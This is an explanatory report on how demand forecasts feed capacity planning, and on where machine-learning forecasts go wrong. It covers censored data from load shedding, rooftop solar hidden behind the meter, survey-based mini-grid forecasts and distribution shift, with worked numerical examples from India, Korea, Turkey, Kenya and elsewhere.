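# Machine learning and optimisation in national energy planning: where model errors do the most damage

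## How a demand forecast becomes a supply decision

In national energy planning, governments, grid operators and utilities estimate how much energy a country will need years ahead and decide what will supply it. They feed a demand forecast into an optimisation model, which computes a low-cost set of power plants, power lines and storage, and then build or sign contracts based on the result. Plans can also cover gas, oil and heat, but most of the evidence on forecasting errors and machine learning is about electricity.

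Planners are starting to use machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past data instead of following rules that a person wrote, for parts of this work. An error in a meter reading or a growth assumption can affect a signed contract or cause a power cut. The damage depends on how much money is committed based on the incorrect figure and whether anybody catches the mistake first.

### From the meter to the contract

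A demand forecast starts with records of how much electricity passed through substations and customers' meters. The Central Electricity Authority's *Guidelines for Medium and Long Term Power Demand Forecast* (2023), the official Indian method, call for at least ten years of these records for each type of customer, from households and irrigation to railways and heavy industry. They also call for forecasters to add suppressed demand, which is the electricity people would have used if not for power cuts or weak networks.

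A demand model turns this history into a forecast. In the Indian method, the planner fits a growth trend to each customer category, adds demand from new uses that the trend cannot capture, such as electric vehicles or hydrogen production, and then adds the losses in the wires. The planner checks the result with a second method, preferably an econometric one.

Because the economy and the weather are uncertain, the planner repeats the exercise for several scenarios. India requires at least three. The "optimistic" scenario assumes high demand, the hottest temperatures and the lowest rainfall, so its label can mislead newcomers.

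The forecast then goes into a capacity expansion model, which computes the cheapest mix of plants, storage and lines that meets the forecast demand. ESMAP's *Mathematical formulation* describes one such model, which is from the World Bank's energy programme and has been used to study dozens of countries. The plan has to respect physical limits. Plants cannot exceed their maximum output or change it too fast, wind and solar output depends on the hour, and power lines can carry only so much.

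A cheap plan may still cause power shortages, so planners set a reliability target. Cole, Murphy and colleagues, in *Advanced Guide to Understanding Power System Model Results for Long-Term Resource Plans*, give the common American target as one day with shortages in ten years. Planners often express this as a reserve margin, the capacity above expected peak demand. For large North American areas that run mostly on conventional plants, the margin is commonly 10 to 20 percent. ESIG (2026), an association of grid specialists, recommends testing the chosen portfolio in a separate, more detailed reliability model, then adjusting the inputs and repeating until the portfolio meets the target.

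A demand forecast leads to procurement or construction. In the sequence that Iowa State University teaches for American regional operators, the load forecast leads to an adequacy assessment, which identifies a need, and a capacity market fills it by paying companies to have plant available. India relies more on contracts. RAP's *Comments to the Central Electricity Authority's draft Guidelines* (2023) point out that distribution companies' forecasts, which are based mainly on historic demand, are key to tariffs and power purchases. Government guidelines suggest that these companies cover at least 75 percent of their required capacity with long-term contracts, according to PSU Watch's *Govt issues guidelines for resource adequacy planning framework for power sector*. A forecast that is too high can therefore commit buyers to payments long before actual demand is known.

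In the last stage, operation, control-room staff run the system that results from earlier decisions. By then, a planning error has become a surplus or a shortage, which they can only manage.

### Annual energy, hourly shape and peak demand

"Demand" covers three quantities, each used for different decisions. Annual energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh), determines how much fuel the system will burn and how much electricity utilities will sell. Peak demand, the highest load in a season or year, determines how much capacity the country needs. The hourly shape, or how load varies over the day and year, determines what kind of capacity is useful. As Cole and colleagues note, widespread electric heating could move the peak from summer afternoons to winter, when solar panels contribute little. CEA I-Tésé's *Sensitivity analysis of load profiles* (2025), from a French research institute, adds that even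 small changes in heat-pump use or car charging can significantly alter system stress.

India's guidelines derive the peak from annual energy by means of a load factor, which is the energy actually required divided by what the system would need if it ran at its peak all year:

load factor = annual energy ÷ (peak demand × hours in the year)

Indian states and distribution companies have had load factors between 40 and 80 percent. The planner projects the factor from its past trend, adjusts it if the customer mix is changing, and solves for the peak. Local peaks fall at different times, so the guidelines include a correction for adding them up. For India as a whole, the sum of the local peaks is 1.13 times the combined peak.

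A South Korean forecast shows how much an estimate of peak demand can depend on the load factor. According to The Korea Times' *Power demand forecast to increase nearly 30% by 2040*, the government expects annual consumption to rise by 20 to 26 percent, from 549.8 TWh in 2024 to between 657.6 and 694.1 TWh in 2040. It expects the peak to rise by 32 to 38 percent, from about 100 gigawatts (GW) now to between 131.8 and 138.2 GW. A planner who forecast consumption exactly but assumed that the peak would grow in proportion would arrive at 120 to 126 GW, about 12 GW too low in either scenario.

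Some planners therefore model different measures of demand separately. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Electricity Demand Forecasting Methodology* (AEMO, 2023) has individual chapters on annual consumption, maximum and minimum demand, and half-hourly demand. AEMO has since revised the method and now forecasts data centres as a separate component (AEMO, 2025).

### Operating forecasts and planning forecasts

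An operating forecast covers the next hours or days. Control rooms use it to decide which plants to start and how much reserve to hold, and they know by the following evening if it was wrong. A planning forecast covers the next one to thirty years, and planners use it to decide what to build or contract. Under India's guidelines, the medium term is one to five years and the long-term forecast should cover at least ten. The *2026 Regional Electricity Outlook* (2026) from ISO New England, the grid operator for six US states, describes a forecast of up to 20 years that helps determine how much transmission the region will need and how many generating resources it must secure.

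How far ahead a forecast looks matters a great deal for machine learning, because these methods need many past examples of what they predict. Ten years of hourly metering contain about 87,600 readings over 3,650 days, so a model of tomorrow's load can train on thousands of cases with known outcomes, including heat waves, public holidays and many ordinary weekdays. The same ten years contain only ten annual totals and no complete example of a ten-year-ahead forecast.

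Collecting more years of data helps only slowly. Thirty annual totals give twenty pairs of years a decade apart, but at most two of those decades do not overlap. A single recession or wave of air-conditioner purchases would therefore affect most of the sample. Finer metering does not solve the problem. Hourly records contain a lot of information on how load responds to a hot evening, which is useful for forecasting the shape and peak of demand, but little about how many people will buy electric cars in the 2030s.

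### The models

Regression is the simplest forecasting method. The planner assumes that demand depends on income, temperature and perhaps a few other variables, and estimates the effect of each from past data. The econometric check in India's guidelines uses economic output as one such variable. Reviewers can easily see the assumptions in the equation and challenge them.

Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is it hotter than 30 degrees? is it a weekend?), and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. *DemandCast* (2025) applies the method to hourly demand in 56 countries. Standard trees handle irregular patterns well but do not extend a trend beyond the range of their data, so the modeller has to account for long-run growth another way.

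Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of simple calculations with weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs fit past demand. They can represent complicated combinations of inputs, such as a hot evening at the end of a hot week, but they generally need plenty of data to do so reliably. Pretrained time-series models are mostly large neural networks that developers have trained on collections of series from many fields. A forecaster can apply one to a new series with little or no further training. That looks attractive where local records are short, though records from another country reflect that country's conditions.

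The capacity expansion model takes a demand forecast as an input, along with costs and constraints, and searches for the cheapest plan that meets the demand and satisfies the constraints. In linear optimisation, every cost and constraint is a straight-line relation, and a plan may include any fraction of a power plant. Mixed-integer optimisation, which the World Bank model uses, adds whole-number choices, such as whether to build a plant. Neither method needs to learn from past data, so a country's planning model can be very advanced without using any machine learning.

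### Percentage error and bias

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For each period, the forecaster divides the size of the gap between actual and forecast demand by actual demand, then averages the results. Bias keeps the sign of each error, so it shows whether the forecasts run persistently high or low. Suppose peak demand is 100 GW in each of four years and two planners forecast it as follows.

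| | Actual peak (GW) | Forecast A (GW) | Forecast B (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 103 | 103 |
| Year 2 | 100 | 97 | 103 |
| Year 3 | 100 | 103 | 103 |
| Year 4 | 100 | 97 | 103 |
| MAPE | | 3% | 3% |
| Average bias | | 0% | +3% |

The two forecasts are equally good on MAPE but very different for a decision to build. A planner who trusts forecast B will pay for 3 GW of capacity that stays surplus every year, while the errors in forecast A cancel out over the life of a power station.

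India's guidelines use MAPE to check the growth rates in a forecast. The forecaster starts from a base year three years back, forecasts the next two years, compares the results with actual demand, and corrects the growth rates if MAPE exceeds, say, 2 percent. This check is sensible, but it covers only two years. If demand grows at 5 percent a year and the forecaster assumes 6, the forecast is about 1 percent too high after one year and 2 percent too high after two. The average error is about 1.4 percent, so the forecast passes. Over ten years from a correct starting point, the same assumed growth rate makes the forecast almost 10 percent too high.

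### Where public bodies use machine learning in planning

New England's grid operator now uses machine learning in an official planning forecast. Its older method relied mainly on annual energy and seasonal peaks. *ISO-NE enhances long-term forecast as region’s energy use evolves* (ISO New England, 2025) announced hourly projections over ten years and beyond, and *2026 Final Draft Load Forecast* (Rojo, 2026) confirms that the operator adopted the hourly method for its 2025 forecast.

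ISO New England forecasts base load with "linear regression and neural networks", according to its 2026 method description. A model of daily energy feeds 24 further models, one for each hour of the day, and the inputs include weather and calendar variables. Electric vehicles, heat pumps and behind-the-meter solar (panels on the customer's side of the meter, which appear on the grid only as lower demand) have separate forecasts that start at county level. This separation seems reasonable because the learned models only have to capture how ordinary load responds to weather and date, for which there are many examples.

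In September 2025, China's National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration called for using AI to forecast energy supply and demand and to generate grid plans (*Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*, 2025). They list grid planning and day-to-day dispatch as separate applications. By 2027 they want at least five specialised large models used extensively in power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas, along with at least ten demonstration projects and 100 technical standards. By 2030 they want the country's energy AI to be generally world-leading. These are adoption targets, and none specifies how accurate a planning forecast must be.

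The Chinese systems already in use mostly help to operate existing plant. *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (王, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a platform that a hydropower company in Sichuan launched in July 2026 for forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading. A company official credits its AI model with cutting the time needed to analyse river inflow and plan operations from one or two hours to about ten minutes, and with raising the accuracy of inflow forecasts by around 5 percent. The article also covers virtual power plants, which coordinate car chargers and other small resources. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for an AI-powered power system, but that too is an intention.

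In April 2025 India's Central Electricity Authority launched STELLAR, a capacity expansion model that it planned to give free of charge to states and distribution companies. Swain and Menghani (2026), who work at the authority, describe STELLAR as linear programming in *Strategic Electricity System Expansion for Net-Zero Transition using the STELLAR Model* and don't mention machine learning. The launch statement in Indian PSU's *State Of Art Totally Indigenously Developed Resource Adequacy Model Launched* (2025) doesn't mention it either, but lists the operating limits of power plants, demand response, storage and least-cost solutions. Readers of the news coverage could still take STELLAR for an AI system, because the power minister launched it again in December 2025 at a national conference on AI and machine learning, as Energetica India's *AI and ML to Transform India’s Power Sector* (2025)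 reports.

In Swain and Menghani's results, India's installed capacity has to grow from 500 GW to more than 4,000 GW by 2055. The official forecasting guidelines are conventional. They explain trend-fitting and weighted averages with worked spreadsheet examples and allow "other advanced statistical tools", but do not mention machine learning.

In October 2026 the authority held a two-day conference in Delhi on making the power sector "AI enabled". The themes listed in IANS's *Global conference on making India's power sector AI-enabled to kick off* (2026) range from conventional generation and grid stability to cybersecurity and supply chains, but do not include long-term demand forecasting. Ministers at the event spoke about grid management, predictive maintenance and forecasting outages, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance*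 (2026). The power secretary urged the industry to move beyond pilot projects and promised a national framework for sharing electricity data, according to Business Standard's *National electricity data sharing norms to be launched soon* (2026). Participation would be voluntary under the current proposal. The authority also has 54 officers working on AI. A few days after the conference, the ministry published a five-year roadmap for distribution companies on smart meters and AI-based systems, according to Business Standard's *Power ministry launches framework for digitalisation of distribution sector* (2026).

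The shared data could later improve planning forecasts. *Power utilities turn to AI, ML amid rising demand* (Rajput, 2026) reports that state utilities are turning to machine learning for short, medium and long-term demand forecasts. The officials in the article describe the benefits they expect but give no measured accuracy. Some of the trouble they hope to relieve also has causes other than poor forecasting. Generation in 2024–25 was 28,790 million kilowatt-hours against a target of 32,100 million, and the article attributes the shortfall to problems with coal supply and equipment and to maintenance shutdowns at thermal plants. A better demand forecast would not have fixed those problems, though it might have let the utilities buy replacement power earlier and more cheaply.

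Few records trace harm to a machine-learned planning forecast, perhaps partly because adoption is recent. New England first used its hourly method for the 2025 forecast, so nobody can compare its ten-year figures with actual demand until the mid-2030s. Most documented planning failures involved conventional forecasts or political decisions. Such a failure is informative about machine learning if its cause would also affect a learned model, as a short history or missing data would, but much less so if a government overruled its forecasters.

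## Missing and misleading metering data

Every demand model, from a trend line to a neural network, depends on meter readings, which can differ from the amount of electricity people wanted or used. The readings may cover only a few years or have gaps. Power cuts and rooftop solar panels lower the recorded load, and homes without a connection are not recorded. These faults affect conventional forecasts too, but a flexible model can fit faulty data more closely, and planners may then take its low error as proof that it works.

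### Short and broken histories

Turkey publishes annual residential electricity use for each of its 81 provinces. In *Machine learning for subnational residential electricity demand forecasting to 2050*, Gulaydin and Mourshed (2025) used the figures for 2008 to 2023, which gave them 16 values per province. They first fitted a separate linear regression to each province. Only nine of these models explained more than 90 percent of the variation in demand, and fifteen did worse than predicting the average every year. Machine learning models trained on one province at a time did not help, as they often produced flat or unrealistic trends. Gulaydin and Mourshed attributed this to a lack of data.

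Benghazi, in Libya, has even less data. *Data-driven Insights for Informed Decision-Making* (Agaal, Essgaer and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the area's load, generation and shortages for 2025 using daily data from two years. It uses 2019 because load shedding (deliberate power cuts that keep the rest of the grid running) was frequent, and 2023 because supply was fairly stable. Of the six methods compared, a neural network designed for sequences had the lowest errors.

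Those errors are weak evidence about 2025. Demand may have grown between 2019 and 2023, and supply certainly improved, but no method can separate the two effects with only two years to compare. The researchers also filled gaps by interpolating between neighbouring readings and smoothed extreme values. Smoothing makes a series easier to predict, but it can flatten the peaks that determine how much capacity a city needs.

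### Demand that power cuts hide

When a utility sheds load, its sales fall below what customers would have bought. Economic Consulting Associates' *Coping with load shedding when forecasting power demand* (2020) notes that standard methods then underestimate future demand, and that practical forecasting guides have largely overlooked the problem. Sackey, Levin and Nock (2022), in *Latent demand for electricity in sub-Saharan Africa*, reviewed 57 papers on electricity demand in the region and found that only three included demand the grid was failing to serve.

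In a hypothetical city, residents want 700 MW on a 25-degree evening and another 20 MW for every extra degree. The power stations can supply only 850 MW, so on hot evenings the operator cuts off some districts. A planner fits a straight line to the recorded load.

| Evening temperature | Demand with full supply (MW) | Recorded load (MW) | Fitted line (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 700 | 700 | 725 |
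| 30 °C | 800 | 800 | 775 |
| 35 °C | 900 | 850 | 825 |
| 40 °C | 1,000 | 850 | 875 |

The fitted line rises by 10 MW per degree, half the true figure. Its MAPE against the recorded load is only about 3 percent, but it underestimates demand on the hottest evening by 125 MW. Gradient-boosted trees could match the recorded load exactly, because they can represent a load that stops rising at 850 MW. They would then underestimate demand that evening by even more, 150 MW, even though their measured error would be zero. Testing the model on another rationed year would not reveal this underestimate, because that year's records would have the same ceiling.

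If the planner builds enough to supply 875 MW, the cuts on hot evenings continue and the next few years of records seem to confirm the forecast. Sackey and colleagues warn that such underestimates can be self-fulfilling.

Rationing also makes it harder to tell why load is low. In South Africa, according to UNU-WIDER's *Watts happening to work?*, load shedding results mainly from frequent breakdowns at the national utility. Recorded load there can drop because a coal unit has failed, and a model without outage data would have to attribute the drop to the weather, the calendar or the economy.

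Nobody knows exactly how much demand to add back to metered consumption. Energy for Growth Hub's *How big is Nigeria's power demand?* (2019) compares estimates of the country's on-grid demand in 2015, and the highest is about three times the lowest. The estimates differ partly because they use different scenario assumptions. Analysts also struggle to estimate how much power Nigerians get from small, unregulated petrol and diesel generators. Some of that demand would move to the grid if it were reliable.

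A uniform correction would be wrong for many customers even if the national total were right. In the Lebanese survey in *Household coping mechanisms under grid failure* (2026), over 65 percent of respondents had some unmet demand that a working national grid would satisfy at 2025 prices. Unmet demand was generally highest in homes that relied on solar panels alone and lowest in homes that combined solar with a diesel supply, and richer households had less. A planner who scaled up every district's demand by the same percentage would probably allow too little for the poor ones.

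### Solar panels behind the meter

Behind-the-meter generation causes a different error, because customers get the electricity they want but the grid's records miss part of it:

recorded load = consumption − the customer's own generation

Suppose a region's midday consumption grows from 1,000 to 1,100 MW while the output of its rooftop panels grows from 50 to 300 MW. The recorded midday load, which is consumption minus rooftop output, falls from 950 to 800 MW. A model fitted to these records would project a further decline, although people are using more electricity. The grid still has to supply everything after sunset, when the panels produce nothing, and replace much of their 300 MW on a heavily overcast day.

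Forecasters can avoid this by estimating consumption and solar output separately, as New England's grid operator does, but many don't. *Review of Integrated Resource Planning and Load Forecasting Techniques in India* (Patankar, Prem and Weston, 2023) found that Indian distribution companies, which forecast mainly from past sales, typically leave rooftop solar out of the inputs. These are conventional forecasts, but a neural network given the same sales figures would also lack information about rooftop solar.

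Some evidence suggests that separating metered demand into its components makes forecasts more accurate. *Inferring behind-the-meter demand components from net load via inverse optimization* (2024) describes a method that splits a household's metered demand into a steady part and a flexible part that responds to prices. Forecasting the two parts and adding them up was more accurate than forecasting the metered total directly. The study covers household appliances, so it supports separation in general more than any particular method of estimating solar output. For solar, a planner would also need to know how many panels people have installed, which is uncertain during a rapid expansion such as Pakistan's solar boom.

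### DemandCast and what its error measures

*DemandCast*, an open-source model from the organisation Open Energy Transition, is meant to help planners in countries with little data of their own. It learns from places that publish hourly demand data and produces an hourly demand profile for any country.

The developers first collected public demand records from 56 countries, covering 2000 to 2025 where available. They divided some large countries into regions. They then added data on population, economic output per person, annual electricity demand per person and hourly temperatures in the most populated areas.

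They then converted each hour's demand into a share of the year's total, so that a small country and a large one become comparable:

Dₙ(t) = [D(t) ÷ D_Y] × [H_available ÷ H_year]

Here D(t) is demand in hour t, D_Y is total demand for the year, H_available is the number of hours with data and H_year is the number of hours in the year. A country that uses 87.6 TWh a year has an average load of 10 GW, and an hour at 12 GW accounts for about 0.0137 percent of its annual total. The second bracket corrects for missing hours. If half the hours are missing and the total covers only the recorded hours, each recorded hour's share is twice as large as it should be, and multiplying by one half corrects it.

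XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees, learns to predict this share from the weather and economic data. To get megawatts, the user multiplies the predicted profile by an estimate of annual demand from another source.

The model trained on about 6 million hourly observations. The developers held back the last available year in each region for testing, about 660,000 hours in total, and the average MAPE was 9.2 percent. Regional errors ranged from 2.3 percent in France and Spain to 19.4 percent in Alberta, Canada. India's was 10.0 percent and South Africa's 11.6 percent. Pakistan's rose from 11.0 percent in the training years to 13.9 percent in the test year. Rooftop solar may be part of the reason, but the developers do not examine this.

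The two best results are somewhat suspect. France's error fell from 11.6 percent in training to 2.34 percent in the test, and Spain's fell from 6.3 percent to the same figure. Models rarely do that much better on data they have not learned from, so those test records may be unusual. The next lowest error is Ireland's, at 4.1 percent.

The average is also a poor guide to how well the model would perform in a country without records. The developers split the data by year, and 85 of the 88 regions in their results appear in both the training and the test data. For these regions, the test measures how well the model predicts another year in a place it was trained on. Only China, Nigeria and Canada's Yukon territory appear in the test data alone. Their errors were 8.9, 8.9 and 12.5 percent, which is encouraging, but three regions are a small sample, and the training data included eight Canadian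 provinces. A stricter test would leave each country, or each group of similar countries, out of the training data in turn.

Where power is short, a model can predict load accurately without predicting demand. The Nigerian model predicted the hourly shape of load on a grid that leaves much of its demand unserved, so even a perfect score would not show what Nigerians would use with a full supply.

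Because the model predicts only the shape, the 9.2 percent leaves out any error in the annual total. If a planner's estimate of the 2040 total is 20 percent too low, every hour of the rescaled profile will also be 20 percent too low. For a fast-growing country, the annual total is probably harder to forecast than the shape. *DemandCast* also gives a single value for each hour, without an uncertainty range. The developers acknowledge this limitation, call it particularly relevant to long-term planning and intend to work on probabilistic forecasts.

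### Homes that have never had a connection

A village without electricity has no load to measure, so developers usually ask residents what they would use. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from mini-grids, small local networks that typically run on solar panels and batteries.

*Accuracy of energy-use surveys in predicting rural mini-grid user consumption* (Blodgett, Dauenhauer and colleagues, 2017) compared survey answers with later meter readings for 154 customers of eight mini-grids in Kenya. Before the grids opened, customers had listed the appliances they owned or hoped to buy and the hours they would use them. The forecast multiplied each appliance's power rating by its hours of use and added up the results, giving an average of 470 watt-hours a day per customer. Actual use averaged 113. The mean absolute error was 426 watt-hours, almost four times actual consumption.

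Hopes about future purchases explain part of the error. Customers had expected to own cookers, microwaves and kettles, but the researchers did not find these when they visited two of the villages two years later. People also misjudged their current use. When the researchers recalculated consumption from the appliances they found and the hours customers now reported, the error was still 286 watt-hours a day, while that group actually used 182 watt-hours a day.

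Machine learning extracted only a little more from such answers. CrossBoundary's *Machine Learning to Predict Mini-Grid Consumption* (2019) covers 1,599 households at 31 sites in Kenya and Tanzania, each interviewed for about two hours on 300 variables. The best model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), had an error of 65 percent per customer. The most useful variable, the customer's own estimate of consumption, accounted for only 12 percent of the model's predictive power. These households had already had electricity for at least six months, so answers from unconnected villages would probably be less accurate.

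*Predicting initial electricity demand in off-grid Tanzanian communities using customer survey data* (Allee, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for 1,378 customers. The best model was a LASSO, a linear regression that drops inputs with little predictive value. Its median error was 66 percent for a single connection and 37 percent for a whole site, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Models that used survey data were still more accurate than one that did not. The researchers recommend shorter questionnaires that focus on the appliances people already own.

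Surveys usually overpredict consumption, but some underpredict it, so a developer cannot correct them by lowering every forecast. At one Kenyan site in CrossBoundary's report, the developer built a 30 kW mini-grid based on a survey forecast, but actual consumption required one almost three times as large. The report does not mention machine learning in that forecast.

Satellite images can be used to predict electricity consumption without interviews. Fobi, Mugyenyi and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Levels of Household Electricity Consumption in Low-Access Settings*, matched the bills of 20,000 Kenyan households with images of their buildings taken before the households' electricity use had stabilised. They trained a neural network to sort homes into low users, at no more than 30 kWh a month, and high users, at 60 or more. It correctly classified 70 percent of the low users and 66 percent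 of the high users, whereas guessing would get about half right.

That result is modest, and the task was easier than a planner's because the researchers left out homes that used between 30 and 60 kWh, which make up 28 percent of the single-household customers in their data. Accuracy fell when they included these homes. The method still did far better than the common shortcut of assuming that new customers will use as much as existing ones in the same constituency, which identified 99 percent of high users but only 2 percent of low users. Utilities tend to connect wealthier homes first, so the average bill of existing customers overstates what later ones will use. This error could change the choice between a grid connection and a cheaper off-grid supply.

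The satellite model may have a milder form of the same bias. All the homes in its training data eventually got a connection, and homes that remain unconnected may use less electricity, if connected, than similar-looking homes in that data.

### How well the remedies work

Borrowing data from other places helps when the places are alike in the relevant respects. In Turkey, Gulaydin and Mourshed pooled data from all 81 provinces and trained each model on the combined data. In tests on 2020 to 2023, a random forest had a MAPE of 17.4 percent, compared with 30.9 percent for a linear regression. Pooling did not guarantee accuracy, as a neural network for sequences had a MAPE of 51.2 percent on the same data. The provinces share a government, a national economy and a statistical office, which makes them easier to combine than separate countries.

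Fobi and colleagues had no good building outlines for Kenya, so they first trained their network to recognise buildings using 6.9 million outlines from Uganda. This raised its score for classifying Kenyan electricity consumption from 0.63 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Roofs and walls look similar in both countries, but consumption may also depend on national tariffs and policies. To classify consumption, the network used Kenyan electricity bills as training data.

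In a simpler version from the Kenyan mini-grids, Blodgett and colleagues used the average consumption in one village to predict the average in another. The mean absolute error was 75 watt-hours a day per customer. The surveys' error was 357 when their forecasts were added up for all the villages, which is a closer comparison than the figure the paper uses, 426 for individual customers. The improvement is still large, although 75 is two-thirds of average use. The method also fails where a village is unusual. Customers in Entesopia averaged 230 watt-hours a day and those in the other seven villages 84, so a developer who relied on the others would have built far too little there.

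Planners can check a model against sample metering, in which a utility measures a few homes closely and applies the results to many. *A bottom up weather sensitive residential demand model* (2020) estimates Nigerian household demand from appliance use, and its error was 6 percent in a small metering trial. The model's estimates of national household demand still range from 3,829 to 6,605 MW, so a good match in a few homes evidently leaves a lot of uncertainty about the country.

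The sample also has to include the heavy users. The top tenth of customers in the eight Kenyan villages consumed 46 percent of the electricity. A random sample of 20 customers from a large population would include none of the top tenth about one time in eight.

Short outages are straightforward to correct for. On days with interruptions, Blodgett and colleagues used customers' past consumption to estimate what they would probably have used during the outage, and added that amount. The average adjustment was only 2.9 percent, and they discarded any day on which they would have had to estimate more than 30 percent. A country with daily rationing would lose too much data under that rule.

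For heavier rationing, planners can change the way the model learns. A Tobit model, which economists have used since the 1950s, treats a rationed reading as a minimum. Hüttel, Rodrigues and Pereira (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, apply the idea to neural networks. Training searches for the settings that maximise this sum:

Σ (normal hours) log φ(y) + Σ (rationed hours) log [1 − Φ(y)]

Here y is the recorded load, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a bell curve centred on the model's prediction. The model scores well in a normal hour if its prediction is close to the recorded load, and in a rationed hour if it assigns a high probability to demand above the recorded load. In the made-up city, the two cooler evenings imply that demand rises by 20 MW per degree. Extending that trend to the two hot evenings gives demand of 900 and 1,000 MW, which is consistent with a ceiling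 of 850 MW, so the model can recover the true relationship.

Hüttel and colleagues tested the method on electric-car charging in Copenhagen, where a station with two plugs cannot record demand from a third car while both are in use. They used GPS tracks to study how full stations and competing operators hide demand, which happened up to 61 percent of the time in some areas. Models that accounted for hidden demand predicted actual demand better than models that did not. To use the method, a utility would need a reliable log of which districts it cut off and when. It would also have to assume that demand follows the same pattern above the ceiling as below it. After years of rationing, it could not check this assumption because it would have no observations above the ceiling.

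Economic Consulting Associates suggest cruder options. A planner can sort the hours of the year from highest load to lowest and extend the flattened top of the curve, using countries without load shedding as a guide. This works only if the missing part is small. The planner can also estimate demand by adding up the electricity that appliances would use, or start from a target for electricity access and assume a level of use per home. The results depend heavily on such assumptions. In one study of sub-Saharan Africa that the consultancy cites, a moderate access target implied more than five times as much capacity in 2030 as a forecast based on economic growth.

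When methods disagree this much, a planner should use a wide range of demand projections in the capacity expansion model. Published ranges are often narrow. Gulaydin and Mourshed project that Turkey's residential demand will reach 116.7 ± 2.9 TWh in 2050, a margin of 2.5 percent after 27 years. Errors in individual provinces partly cancel in a national total, but 16 years of data are hardly enough to justify such a narrow range.

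Past errors are a better guide to how wide the forecast range should be. Allee and colleagues' demand forecasts were off by more than 37 percent at half of their sites, so a mini-grid developer with similar data should expect errors that large about half the time. Economic Consulting Associates recommends updating the forecast regularly and designing systems that can be expanded, for instance by reserving land for more solar panels. If power cuts continue after a utility adds capacity, the utility learns that demand was higher than its meters had shown.

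## Forecasting conditions the training data do not contain

Even complete and accurate meter readings cover only the past. Planners need forecasts for hotter summers, richer households and equipment that few people own yet, and control room operators occasionally face a day unlike any in their records. A model that fits the past closely can still go badly wrong in these conditions, because its training data contain no examples of them that could correct its errors.

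### Changed inputs and changed behaviour

A demand model learns from past data how demand, y, depends on inputs, x, such as temperature, date and income. P(x) is the distribution of the inputs, or how often each combination occurs, and P(y|x) is the distribution of demand for a given set of inputs. Distribution shift is a difference in either distribution between the conditions a model trained on and those in which people use it.

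The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes when a region whose hottest recorded day was 40 °C reaches 44 °C. Residents may use their air conditioners as past patterns suggest, but the model has no example of such a day. The distribution of demand for given inputs, P(y|x), changes when many households replace gas boilers with heat pumps, because a freezing evening then brings more load than an equally cold one did five years earlier. A cluster of new data centres also changes P(y|x) by raising load at every temperature.

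A forecaster can spot an unfamiliar input in advance by comparing tomorrow's temperature with the training data. But a change in the relation between temperature and load shows up only in the forecast errors, once the actual load is known. A forecast for the 2040s usually involves both problems, and its errors will be known too late to help planners.

### Why tree models stop at the edge of their data

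Suppose a grid's load on hot afternoons rises by 1 GW for every degree Celsius, and the highest temperature in the training data is 40 °C, when load was 50 GW.

| Temperature | Actual load (GW) | Tree forecast (GW) | Error (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 °C | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 42 °C | 52 | 50 | −2 |
| 44 °C | 54 | 50 | −4 |

A decision tree sorts past days into groups and predicts a new day's load as the average of the group it falls into. If the highest temperature threshold in the tree is 39 degrees, every hotter day gets the same forecast of about 50 GW. Gradient boosting and random forests have the same limit because they combine the forecasts of many trees, each of which is constant above its highest threshold.

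At 44 °C the forecast is 4 GW too low, about 7 percent of the actual load. Ten such hours would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the year's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the usual measure of accuracy, but they could determine how much capacity the grid needs.

A straight line would give the right answer here only because the example uses a constant slope. Real load may level off once every air conditioner is running at full power, or climb faster if the heat drives people to buy more of them. Neural networks generally continue a trend past the data, in a direction that depends on the few hottest days in the training set. Any model's forecast at 44 degrees relies on some assumption. For a tree, the assumption is that load stops rising, which is risky when planning for the peak.

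### The lockdowns of 2020

The COVID-19 lockdowns changed P(y|x), the distribution of electricity demand given a model's inputs, within days. Offices, schools and many factories closed and people stayed at home, while the weather and the calendar remained ordinary. A model that relied on temperature and weekday would have tended to forecast too much load for business districts and too little for residential ones, and the forecaster could not have detected the change from those inputs.

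In their study of Turkish provinces, Gulaydin and Mourshed gave their models an input for the share of each year in which schools were shut or taught remotely. Turkish schools stopped normal teaching from 14 March 2020 to 6 September 2021, so this input is about 0.8 for 2020, 0.7 for 2021 and zero for every other year. In the first of two tests, they trained the models on data from 2008 to 2019 and forecast 2020 and 2021. The input was zero throughout the training data, so no model could learn an effect from it. The second test covered 2022 and 2023, and by then the training data included the two affected years.

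The published errors are averages over both tests, so they do not show how far the lockdown years differed from the later ones. The final model made little use of the lockdown input, and Gulaydin and Mourshed conclude that short disruptions matter little in long-term forecasting. That may be right, but the input's low importance is weak evidence for it, because the input was zero in 14 of the 16 years and the model had little data from which to learn its effect.

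Two studies of Turkey's daily demand in 2020 added inputs for curfews or other lockdown measures. Such an input becomes useful once the training data include some weeks of lockdown. It also helps afterwards, because a model retrained in 2021 without one could treat the demand patterns of 2020 as normal.

### Days of extreme load

Extreme weather usually leaves forecasters with a few past examples, which is better than none. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, designed a "few-shot" model, meaning one that adapts from very few examples, to forecast the next 24 hours on such days. It starts from a standard neural network that summarises a set of past days by averaging them. Ordinary days dominate that average, so the new model weights each past day by its similarity to the day ahead:

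wᵢ = exp(sᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(sₖ ÷ τ)

Here sᵢ is a learned similarity score for past day i, the sum runs over all past days in the set, and τ controls how strongly the weight is concentrated on the most similar days. With three past days that score 2, 0 and 0 and a τ of 1, the most similar day gets 79 percent of the weight, instead of the third it would get under equal weighting. The drawback is that the forecast then depends heavily on what happened on that one day.

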